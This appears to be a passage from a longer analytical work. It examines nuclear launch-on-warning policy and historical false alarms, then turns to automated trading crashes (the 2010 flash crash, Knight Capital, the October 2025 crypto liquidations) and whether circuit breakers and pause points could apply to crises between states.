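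Submarines relieve the pressure to launch on warning because an enemy can't easily find them, so a president who waits for proof still has missiles to fire afterwards. Bombers are vulnerable on the runway, but commanders can send them up early and call them back, which they can't do with missiles. Officials on the National Security Council's planning board made this point in 1960, when they doubted that US doctrine would ever permit launching "irrecallable" missiles on a warning alone.

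The danger to the silos may also be smaller than officials feared. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survive a first strike. The surviving missiles would also have fewer targets, since many Russian silos would already be empty.

Submarines help less with the risk that the first warheads will kill the president or cut off his communications. Winnefeld thinks it would be very difficult to get a usable decision from a successor. A safe fleet at sea gives a president who fears this only a partial reason to wait.

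### How the option entered the war plan

The early-warning radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' notice of a missile attack. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a senator that this was long enough to hold an emergency conference and send an order. But a witness recalled that McNamara was furious when an Air Force general used launch on warning as an argument for buying satellites. He said the United States would never launch on warning while he and President Kennedy were in office, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive an attack.

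The United States acquired the equipment for launch on warning anyway. The Air Force told Kennedy in October 1962 that its first twenty Minuteman missiles, once on normal alert, could all launch within thirty seconds. By 1968, planners at the Strategic Air Command considered "fire on warning" the best military answer to one kind of Soviet attack, though "politically unacceptable". In 1969, a White House analyst noted that half the initial reports from one type of radar were false, while a new satellite might produce only one false alarm a year. Those satellites went into service in the early 1970s. Blair recalled practising launch on warning "a hundred times" as a young officer between 1972 and 1974, years before the war plan contained an option by that name.

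Officials who liked launch on warning mostly valued it as a deterrent. Harold Brown, a physicist who later became Carter's defense secretary, argued in 1970 that the mere ability to launch in time would make a Soviet attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works for the Air Force, agreed in 1975 that the United States should have the ability. But they advised against announcing it, and thought the silo missiles were not important enough to justify using it. A 1978 Pentagon study also found value in keeping Soviet leaders guessing. According to the study, a few minutes could be enough for a president to order retaliation, but American policy should not force him to choose that quickly.

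On 1 October 1979 planners added a launch-under-attack option, for Minuteman missiles only, to the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the US nuclear war plan. Two days later, a telephone call at four in the morning woke William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that one West Coast radar had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile that would land off Oregon. Procedure required the duty officer to bring in Brzezinski and Brown. He held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. Odom wrote that he listened to NORAD repeat its confidence and wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The radar had detected a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

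That month Odom wrote a memo criticizing the new option. He thought the warning system was "just not good enough" to show that the silos were under attack. The planners had aimed the missiles at conventional military targets and at Soviet silos that would already be empty, so the strike would achieve little and could still provoke a major response. If the president then ordered a larger attack, the explosions from the first strike would destroy many of the American warheads that followed. Odom wanted the option cancelled, but his memo probably went no further than Brzezinski. During the 1980s planners enlarged the option to include bombers and submarine missiles.

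Under NSDD 13, President Reagan's directive on nuclear policy, the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but it had to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about what it would do. Carter's last directive had similarly called launch on warning a capability and denied that it was policy. On paper, then, launch on warning has been an option that a president may decline, but the uncertainty that is supposed to deter an attacker requires that he might use it.

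No later president has ended prompt launch. George W. Bush and Barack Obama both criticised the quick-reaction posture but did not change it. By 2001 Bush would have needed Congress's agreement, because a law dating from 1996 barred the executive from taking the missiles off alert (Burr, *Launch on Warning*, 2001). In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told senators that there would be no new Nuclear Posture Review because the 2018 one was sufficient (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, 2026). In August he described a "relook" at guidance on the use of nuclear weapons (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say*, 2026). *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that the review will recommend more options for limited nuclear war, which is a separate issue from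 how quickly the silo missiles can launch.

Russian policy is harder to document. According to the National Security Archive, President Putin's remarks in October 2018 "strongly suggest" a posture of counter-strike on warning. China appears to be moving the same way. Gebara (2026) told Congress in April that China was shifting its policy toward launch on warning, backed by more than 600 deliverable warheads.

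### November 1979 and June 1980

Odom's radar was one of many sources of error. An early-warning radar in Greenland had once reported echoes from the moon as a missile attack. In a note to Carter, *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) counted seven false alarms between 1960 and 1978. Hart and Goldwater found that duty officers held 78 lower-level conferences in 1979 alone on signals that might have been a threat to North America.

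On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way. Staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false, and they began the procedures for responding to a mass raid. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would run a nuclear war, although the president was not aboard.

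Defense Secretary Brown's explanation to Carter is the best evidence on what stopped the alarm (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command noticed that something was wrong. They received data directly from the satellites and radars as well as through NORAD's computer, and the direct data showed no missiles. In less than six minutes, a threat assessment conference judged the attack false. Brown told Carter that no American nuclear force had gone to a higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown's account is safer to rely on because he wrote it within two weeks and had access to the records, though he also had a reason to reassure the president.

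Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained privately to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". NORAD could never reproduce the exact fault.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the next serious alarm. NORAD's computer continually sent a test message to the other command posts to show that the lines worked. The message had the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, the chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

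At about 2.26 a.m. a screen at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and the count soon jumped to 200. In less than two minutes bomber crews were on their way to their aircraft to start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) reports that six minutes after the first false display, the same screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. After twelve minutes a Pentagon screen showed 200, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's own screens, which got their data by another route, showed no missiles, and nobody there had a display of what the computer was sending out.

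According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers doubted the data because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, but the alert lasted 33 minutes.

Some of what happened in those minutes was pre-authorized. The Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any indication of attack, so he alerted them while the evidence was still poor. At the Pentagon, the duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But under standing procedure, the conference also triggered preparations to launch the Pacific Command's airborne command post. The plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

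On 6 June, while NORAD was running its system in the same configuration to find the fault, the false data came back, and the crews started their engines again. A software patch installed after the first alarm had failed to catch the error. NORAD then switched to a backup computer and changed the test message. A new instruction also required the duty officer at the Strategic Air Command, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors before alerting the bombers, which added a pause point to a nearly automatic response.

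### The call to Brzezinski

Gates tells the best-known story about these alarms. At three in the morning, Odom called Brzezinski to report that some 250 Soviet missiles were on the way. Brzezinski told him to make sure the bombers were launching and waited for confirmation. Odom called again to say that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski meant to phone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing.

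Sources disagree about the date of the call. Burr's 2001 account puts it in 1980, while the National Security Archive's 2012 posting gives 9 November 1979. Brzezinski named a date in November 1979 when a reporter asked him in 2013, according to WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*. The arms control campaigner Daryl Kimball revised his essay *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) in 2020 to take account of newly declassified documents, and it now dates the call to 3 June 1980.

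June fits the documents better. Odom wrote of that night's conference call, "I monitored the call last night – eerie", in a note that the National Security Archive published in 2020. The June counts of 200 missiles and then 2,020 are also close to Gates's 250 and then 2,200. Gates blamed an exercise tape, but that was the cause of the November alarm, so he or Brzezinski probably mixed up the two nights.

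The June date also makes the story a little less alarming, because by the time the larger number appeared, the Strategic Air Command had already telephoned NORAD and been told there were no missiles. But Brzezinski may have been the last person in the chain to find out, which is worrying because he was about to call the president.

### September 1983 and January 1995

On 26 September 1983 a newly installed Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched a handful of missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, refused to pass the alert to Moscow, so by this account it led to no action beyond his post. He later said he had defied protocol because nobody would start a war "with only five missiles".

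Petrov reasoned soundly about what an attack should look like, but he had no proof that the alarm was false. By the same reasoning, he would have been wrong if the Americans had opened with a small strike on the Soviet leadership. How close the world came to war that night depends on what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, which was never tested.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a large weather rocket launched from the coast of Norway, which resembled the start of an American attack. President Boris Yeltsin reported that he had activated Russia's mobile nuclear command system. Unlike the alarms caused by a broken chip and a stray test program, this one came from misclassifying a real rocket. Of the four alarms, it is the only one known to have reached a head of state while it was under way.

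### How close was it?

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. Starting the engines protected the bombers, and an attack would have required many further steps, all under senior control. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* relies on their findings to argue that the land-based missiles are not on a hair trigger. The Press (1980), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that the Soviet news agency Tass claimed the world had been "on the brink of a nuclear war" for several minutes. Auditors from the GAO, which investigates federal spending for Congress, told a committee in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

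Brown recommended saying publicly that there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action (Brown 1980, in *False Missile Alerts*). But he told Carter privately that the June alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". He also feared that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

The senators seem right about the events. Nobody took an irreversible step, and the third conference never met. But the political scientist Scott Sagan asks what would have happened in slightly different circumstances. If the Soviets had been testing missiles at that moment, or if the two countries had been in a crisis, officers might have been jumpier and launched the bombers "or worse". In 1980, a reporter asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see the American alert on their own screens and respond to it. An official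 could only hope that the Soviets had equally good safeguards.

### What an alarm is worth

Even a very accurate sensor can give mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a sensor catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 checks when no attack is under way. Suppose also that an attack is under way in 1 of every 10,000 checks. In a million checks, there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would catch 99. The other 999,900 checks would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the about 1,100 alarms, or 9%, would be real.

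If *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, the chance afterwards is 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*)). The table gives this chance for three values of *p*, and then adds a second sensor of the same quality whose errors are independent of the first sensor's.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | After one alarm | If a second sensor agrees | If the second sensor sees nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
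| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 9% |

These inputs are invented, and nobody has measured the chance of a nuclear attack on a given morning. But the arithmetic explains much of what the duty officers did. An alarm that means almost nothing on a quiet day is very likely to be real in a grave crisis, although one in eleven would still be false in the bottom row of the table. In November 1979 relations were calm enough to make officers sceptical from the beginning, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. In a crisis they would have had less reason to be sceptical, because an attack would have been more likely.

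Waiting matters because it gives a second sensor time to check the first. In the middle case, a president who launches on the first alarm is wrong ten times out of eleven. If he can wait a few minutes for a radar to confirm or contradict the satellite, the probability that the attack is real becomes either 99% or 0.1%. The danger of waiting depends on what the enemy could destroy in those minutes, so the survival of submarines also matters to the calculation.

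The second sensor helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first's. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also triggers the second, about 100 false alarms in the example pass the check, along with 98 real ones, and the chance that a confirmed alarm is real drops from 99% to roughly 50%. McDonnell Douglas's analysts had called the chance of two different warning systems reporting matching false alarms "infinitesimal". In June 1980 a single chip put false missiles on the screens of several command posts. An officer who called another post to check might have been told that it saw missiles too. Checking the satellite and radar data worked, because that data did not pass through the chip.

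Newer technology could weaken such checks. Falcone and colleagues worry that attackers could feed false data into warning systems, possibly several at once. They also describe a fictional sergeant in 2028 whose new machine-learning software reports an incoming missile but no longer shows him the raw radar data. Real attacks almost never happen, so software that reports "no attack" will be right day after day, which encourages automation bias.

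### "Decide under attack"

Winnefeld proposes giving the president an option between launching at once and doing nothing. Under "decide under attack", the president could order a retaliation that would begin only after a few hours, using submarines, bombers that had already taken off, and any silo missiles that survived. If the warning proved false, the command system would still be intact, and the president would cancel the order. If it proved real and the president was dead, the forces would carry out the order.

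The proposal aims to keep a president from doubting a real warning and never responding, or believing a false one and starting a war. Winnefeld has watched many exercises and thinks a president would very likely be uncertain in those minutes, which makes both mistakes plausible. A delayed order protects against both and lets the president change the response as he learns more, such as who fired. Falcone and colleagues would let him ready the submarines and silos but keep the bombers on the ground, to avoid alarming a rival over what might be a glitch.

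The delay creates an unusual pause point, because the strike goes ahead unless the president stops it. The order is therefore a pre-authorized response. Winnefeld acknowledges that a false warning could lead to a launch order, and that the president or the means of reaching the forces could then be lost before anyone cancels it. He considers that combination extremely unlikely in peacetime. Falcone and colleagues concede that an attacker could try to cause it by faking an attack on several systems and then cutting communications, but they think the hours of delay and the remaining channels would probably be enough to get a cancellation through. Winnefeld insists that his option differs from Russia's reported "Dead Hand", the semi-automatic Perimeter system, because a president must first give the order.

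Some critics say bombers already provide a recallable response. Winnefeld replies that they are a small part of the force and rarely on alert. Others ask why the United States would still need silos. He would keep them as insurance against a technical failure in the other weapons, and because they allow an immediate launch if the president is certain.

Deterrence is the main argument for keeping that immediate option. An attacker who knows that the silos may be empty when his warheads arrive has less reason to fire. If the United States publicly gave up prompt launch, he could plan on hitting the missiles in their silos. Supporters add that the option has no drawbacks in peacetime and that no president has to use it.

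Kimball would rule out any nuclear use until someone has confirmed a nuclear explosion on the country's own soil. He argues that enough weapons would survive even a massive attack to devastate the attacker, so prompt launch adds risk but hardly any deterrence. Falcone and colleagues argue that having the option can do harm even if it is never used, because a president must then decide within minutes whether to launch, and will have to answer for the consequences of declining if the warning was real.

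The case against relying on prompt launch is strong, because a president with a few minutes and a warning from one sensor will often have far too little evidence. Whether to abolish the option is a harder question, because it depends on how much the surviving submarines alone would deter an attacker, which no false alarm has tested.

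## What happened when trading programs reacted to one another, and did forced halts help?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, prices on American markets at times fell too fast for a person to decide anything, whereas a president warned of a missile attack would have a few minutes. Trading programs did much of the buying and selling, following instructions people had given them beforehand. Exchanges record the time and price of every trade, so economists can trace how one program's sales affected other programs in far more detail than historians can trace the events of July 1914.

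The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the flash crash. Unless another source is named, the times and amounts below come from the edited summary of their joint report that accompanies MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

### A sale with no price limit

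The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Investors use the contract to bet on the whole stock market or protect themselves against a fall. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that each contract was worth about $50,000 and that all E-mini trading took place on one electronic platform run by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

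Investors were already nervous about European government debt. Early that morning, standing orders to buy E-minis totaled nearly $6 billion. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, they had dropped to $2.65 billion.

At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used a program, though it could have gone through an intermediary or had traders enter the orders by hand. The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, at any price and as fast as that rate allowed. The regulators did not name the company. MarketWatch reported that many people blamed Waddell & Reed, a Kansas firm, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the market.

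The sale was a pre-authorized response. Someone approved all of it at the start, and the program then sold at a pace set by trading volume, with no further decision needed. Within the previous year, the same company had made a sale at least as large using a mixture of manual orders and programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell in that earlier sale, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

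| Time (New York) | What happened | E-mini price |
|---|---|---|
| 2.32 p.m. | The program starts selling | Already down on the day |
| 2.41 to 2.44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts that they had just bought | Falls about 3% |
| 2.45:13 to 2.45:27 | The same traders buy and resell over 27,000 contracts | Falls another 1.7% |
| 2.45:28 | The Chicago exchange's safeguard halts trading for five seconds | Unchanged |
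| 2.45:33 | Trading resumes | Steadies, then rises |
| About 2.51 | The program finishes | Rising quickly |
| 3.08 | | Nearly back to its level before the drop |

### The feedback loop

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to hold very little at any time. Their programs and the sale reacted to each other, creating a loop.

1. The program sold 9% of the previous minute's volume.
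2. High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts. They built up a holding of about 3,300, close to the most they normally keep.
3. To reduce that holding they began selling. With too few longer-term buyers about, they were soon passing contracts rapidly back and forth among themselves.
4. Each resale counted as volume, so the program sold faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold.
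5. The price fell and buyers held back. With fewer orders to buy, each further sale lowered the price by more, and the program moved on to the next minute.

Volume is often a fair guide to how much a market can absorb, but the volume rule was a poor one here because the program's own sales had helped to raise volume. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute and the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then resell contracts to one another until volume reaches 20,000 a minute, the program sells 1,800, even though no new buyers have appeared. A minimum price in the program's instructions would have stopped the selling once the market fell below it.

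In the 14 seconds before the halt, high-frequency traders accounted for about 49% of all trading but added only about 200 contracts to their holdings. Orders to buy fell to less than 1% of their morning level.

Between 2.32 and 2.45, investors who meant to hold their positions sold about 30,000 more contracts than similar investors bought. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders and the slower market makers, who also buy and sell all day, never held more than 6,000 contracts between them. Other firms bought most of the extra contracts, and many of these firms were probably buying cheap E-minis and selling the corresponding shares at the same time. This ordinary way of profiting from a price gap spread the fall from Chicago to the stock market.

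### Firms that paused by themselves

Many firms that normally stand ready to buy shares had built pauses into their trading programs. The sudden fall triggered these pauses at about 2.45 p.m., and people at each firm had to decide whether to resume trading. They wondered whether the prices were data errors, and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades and leave them with only one side of a transaction. Some feared that there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

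These were real pause points, and the people who used them had sensible doubts. But many firms withdrew at once while sell orders kept arriving. Some firms tried trading by hand but could follow only a few shares, because trading volume had risen nearly tenfold.

Many of the sell orders came from private investors who had left standing instructions to sell if a share dropped to a certain price. If there was no real buyer, such an order could be filled at a "stub quote", a price far from the market that a dealer posts only to satisfy a rule that it must always quote one. Some shares sold for a penny, so an investor who had meant to sell at $40 could have received one cent a share. At the other extreme, some buyers paid $100,000 for a single share.

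That evening the exchanges and the securities industry's own regulator agreed to cancel every trade priced at least 60% away from the security's 2.40 p.m. level. This covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. An investor who had sold at 59% below the 2.40 p.m. level got nothing back, and many traders complained that the process was opaque.

### Five seconds in Chicago

The E-mini halt worked differently because it stopped buyers and sellers together. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the exchange's computer stops all trades for five seconds when it finds that a chain of standing sell orders would move the price by more than a set amount. For the E-mini, that amount was six index points, or a little over half a percent that afternoon. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the halt, and an auction then sets a new starting price, as at the start of each trading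 day.

The five-second halt was hardly a pause point for a person, since no executive could have studied the situation and reached a decision in that time. But it let new buy orders accumulate before the next sale could use them up. When trading resumed, the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, more than it had sold so far. There were now enough buyers for it to sell them in about six minutes while the price was rising.

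One halt can't prove that halts work in general, and bargain hunters might have pushed the price back up a few seconds later anyway. The timing still suggests that the halt helped, since the price had been falling until the second trading stopped.

### Did high-frequency traders cause the crash?

*Preventing a flash war*, an essay by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton published by the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, compares the crash with a future war between AI systems. It calls high-frequency programs the "primary drivers" of the crash and attributes that finding to the regulators. But the regulators' summary begins with the mutual fund's sale and describes the fast traders' part as a response to it. The essay also says the Dow Jones share index fell over 9% in five minutes. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) gives roughly 9% as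 the fall for the day up to the low point, and the joint report says the major indices lost 5–6% in the sudden plunge.

The 2011 version of *The Flash Crash*, the best-known academic study, by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The later version tests whether they behaved unusually. The economists had records of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts, and classed 16 very active ones as high-frequency traders. They measured how those accounts' holdings rose and fell with the price, second by second, over the three days before the crash. That relationship hardly changed during the fall, although the slower market makers did change their behaviour.

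Selling just before a price drop was normal for the fast traders. On the three days before the crash, they made about 34% of all sales that filled waiting buy orders, and about 55% of those made just before the price moved down a step. The pattern was similar on 6 May, the day of the crash.

This clears the traders of starting the crash or panicking, but a habit that is harmless on an ordinary day can do harm when someone is selling $4.1 billion of contracts in a hurry. Kirilenko and colleagues don't claim that the traders' holdings moved the price, since each affects the other. They also saw only completed trades, so they could not study orders that the traders withdrew. A critic of the industry could reasonably worry about what those orders would show. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* records another concern, that a shock to a few very active firms could harm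 the whole market. In the days before the crash, 16 accounts or fewer did about a third of all E-mini trading.

Other researchers dispute parts of the regulators' account. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the data firm Nanex argued that the mutual fund's program never sent orders that would execute immediately, while the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of its orders were of that type. Menkveld and Yueshen also think the usual link between the prices of E-minis and the main S&P 500 fund may have broken down.

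The best explanation for the crash is that a badly specified instruction was carried out in a thin market full of programs that were each doing roughly what their owners intended. Neither factor is enough on its own to explain it, the size of the sale or the fast traders' habits, because the same company had sold as much before without a crash and the traders behaved the same way on days without one.

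### Knight Capital and the missing off-switch

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost control of its own trading program. It had just installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to market, but a technician missed one of them and nobody checked. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which the new orders happened to switch on. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 and had later moved the code that tracked when its orders were complete.

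The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how 212 small customer orders turned into millions of orders and over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with billions of dollars in unintended stock positions and lost more than $460 million. It agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC 2013).

Knight's staff had forty-five minutes, longer than a Russian missile would take to reach the United States. They had the authority to stop the program, and disconnecting it from the market would have worked, but they did not understand what was wrong. From 8.01 that morning, an internal system had sent 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but it had not marked them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9.30. Senior staff noticed large holdings building up in an account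 with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order, and the monitoring screen didn't display it.

Knight also had no procedure for halting the server software when it malfunctioned. Engineers looked for the fault while the orders kept going out. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which switched on Power Peg there too. A rule to disconnect before investigating would have prevented most of the loss, but it would also have interrupted service to Knight's customers.

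### October 2025: selling by prior agreement

The 2010 sale was one company's choice, but in crypto markets forced selling is part of the terms of trading. Many traders put up a fraction of the value to buy "perpetual futures", contracts that track the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. If a trader puts $1,000 behind a $10,000 position, a 10% fall wipes out that stake, so the exchange's software automatically closes the position before or around that point. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains that exchanges depend on this to keep their assets above what they owe. Each trader has in effect agreed in advance to sell when the price falls, and thousands of others have similar triggers.

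On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell from $122,574 to a low of $104,783, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. One smaller coin briefly dropped from $4 to a tenth of a cent on Binance, a large exchange. In roughly a day, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) notes that crypto trades around the clock and lacks the automatic halts common in other markets. At the worst point, orders at the best bitcoin prices had shrunk by more than 90% on important exchanges.

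Part of the selling was triggered by prices from a single exchange, much like a false alarm from a single sensor. Many traders had borrowed against USDe, a coin designed to stay at one dollar. Its price fell to around 65 cents on Binance but stayed much closer to a dollar on other exchanges. Many products valued the coin at Binance's own price, so thousands of accounts there appeared to have too little collateral, and the software closed positions that would have survived if it had also checked prices elsewhere. FTI Consulting recommends that exchanges combine prices from several markets.

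When forced sales don't raise enough money, an exchange can close the positions of traders who are winning. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counts about $2.05 billion of such closures that day on Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes its trades. Many accounts were closed wholly or partly within five minutes. The rule keeps the exchange solvent, but it can remove a trader's protection just when the trader needs it. Outsiders can't fully check Binance's decisions in the same way, according to *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026).

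Most accounts describe the day as a cascade in which each forced sale set off more. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used Hyperliquid's public records to measure how strong that effect was. The key number is the branching ratio, λ, the dollars of further forced selling that each forced dollar causes:

λ = *k* × *ρ*

Here *k* is the relative fall in price caused by each dollar of forced selling, and *ρ* is the dollar amount of forced selling that a price fall triggers, divided by the relative size of that fall. Suppose a forced sale of $1 million lowers the price by 0.01%, and that fall triggers another $150,000 of forced sales. Then λ is 0.15. The second round causes a third, and so on, so the total is the first sale divided by (1 − λ), or about $1.18 million. At a λ of 0.9 the total would be $10 million, and at 1 the selling would continue until something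 outside stopped it.

Garcia Seuma estimates that λ stayed at about 0.1 to 0.2 throughout the crash. By this measure, the forced sales added perhaps 10–25% to the selling that started them, far from a runaway reaction. One reason is that the exchange's backstop, which takes over positions traders can no longer support, absorbed 63% of the forced selling and kept it off the open market. The crash was severe because the shock was large, many positions were exposed to it, and buyers withdrew.

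The estimate covers one exchange, so it would miss selling that spread through prices on Binance and other exchanges. Still, it suggests that a fast chain of automatic responses is not always explosive. Even without an explosion, people had little time to act, since 88% of the forced selling after the crash began took place within half an hour.

### When halts helped and when they spread the trouble

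A circuit breaker automatically halts activity that passes a set speed or size. The New York Stock Exchange adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, but the fall on 6 May 2010 was not deep enough to trigger them. Within weeks, regulators added a five-minute halt for any large company's shares that moved 10% in five minutes. In May 2012 they approved a replacement, "limit up-limit down", which is described in the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*. It blocks trades outside a price band and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band.

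On 24 August 2015, worries about China's economy sent American shares sharply lower at the opening, and the bands triggered 1,278 halts that day. The trouble centred on exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single one. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, safeguards on the New York Stock Exchange delayed the opening of nearly half the securities that the funds held. Dealers then could not reliably work out what a fund was worth. Fund prices dropped steeply, which set off more halts.

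The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes all 1,278 halts to 327 funds and similar products, which is probably a mistake. Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* cites an estimate of more than 1,000 fund halts, or about 85% of the total, and 85% of 1,278 is about 1,090. On either count, a safeguard in one part of the market helped cause halts in another. National Law Review's *Research Note* (2016) lists the exchanges' lack of a uniform approach as one of the subjects that SEC staff examined. But the delayed openings can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks companies on the Nasdaq, a different exchange, also swung wildly.

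China introduced a market-wide rule for halting trading at the start of 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, trading stopped for the rest of the day. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day. On 7 January it fell 5% within a quarter of an hour of the opening, and after the pause its loss reached 7% in a minute or two. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

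Critics of the Chinese rule blamed the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so bring it closer. An investor who needs cash by tonight would normally wait out a 4% fall in the hope of a better price. But if another 3% fall will close the market until tomorrow, waiting could leave her unable to sell in time, so she sells now, even if she doesn't think the shares are worth any less. Others do the same, and each sale makes the closure more likely.

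The magnet effect is difficult to prove because a market near its limit is usually falling for other reasons too. China's currency was weakening that week, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. To isolate the effect, a researcher would have to compare falls towards a limit with equally bad falls where no limit applied. But the Chinese design gave traders strong reasons to rush. The second limit was only two percentage points below the first, and anyone who had not sold before the market reached it had to wait until the next day.

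American rules set wider limits. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The first limit halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. On 16 March the index closed 12% down without reaching the 13% limit. This is mild evidence against a strong magnet effect, since traders had good reason to be frightened and the next halt was close.

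The halts of March 2020 did not end the decline. On three of the four days, the index closed below its level at the halt. A halt can help when prices have fallen because buyers are briefly missing, as in May 2010. When investors have good reason to think companies are worth less, a halt can give them time to check the news and their own finances, but prices will probably keep falling afterwards.

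### What a market has that two states lack

Five conditions helped the successful halts. Everyone traded in the same place, or in places that followed the same rule. An authority could stop all the traders without their consent. The stop began and ended for everyone at the same time. Officials could cancel some of the worst trades afterwards. The losses were financial, so people could repay them or insure against them. The table compares American markets with two states in a crisis.

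| Condition | American markets | Two states in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One venue | Yes for the E-mini; shares trade on several exchanges with some common rules | No; a clash at sea can continue in cyberspace or on land |
| One referee | Yes; exchanges and regulators can bind every trader | No; outsiders can mediate but rarely compel |
| A shared clock | Yes, along with a common record of trades | Partly; states can agree on an hour but may dispute what has happened |
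| Acts that someone can cancel | Often, within limits | Sometimes, as with a mobilization order or a blocked network; never with a missile that has struck |
| Losses in money | Yes | Only in part; people die, and governments lose territory or standing |

The most important difference between markets and combat is that an exchange can stop everyone from trading. The Chicago exchange didn't need the consent of the mutual fund or the fast traders to halt trading, because its computer won't execute anybody's orders during a halt. Brown, Gould and Hamilton acknowledge in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay that combat has no such central control, and suggest that a treaty could build a circuit breaker into military AI systems. Each government would then have to trust that its rival's system had really stopped.

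The magnet effect would probably be worse between states, because they could lose more than money if a halt caught them. A general who expects a compulsory standstill at noon has a reason to take a bridge at eleven, and an opponent who knows this has a reason to move at ten. The German planners who wanted to take Liège before its defenders were ready had a similar reason to move early.

Some participants in a crisis may also want it to get worse. The mutual fund in 2010 was trying to protect its investments and presumably wanted a good price for its contracts. But if Copeland is right about Germany's aims in 1914, Bethmann wanted to avoid delay because it might have led to a settlement he didn't want.

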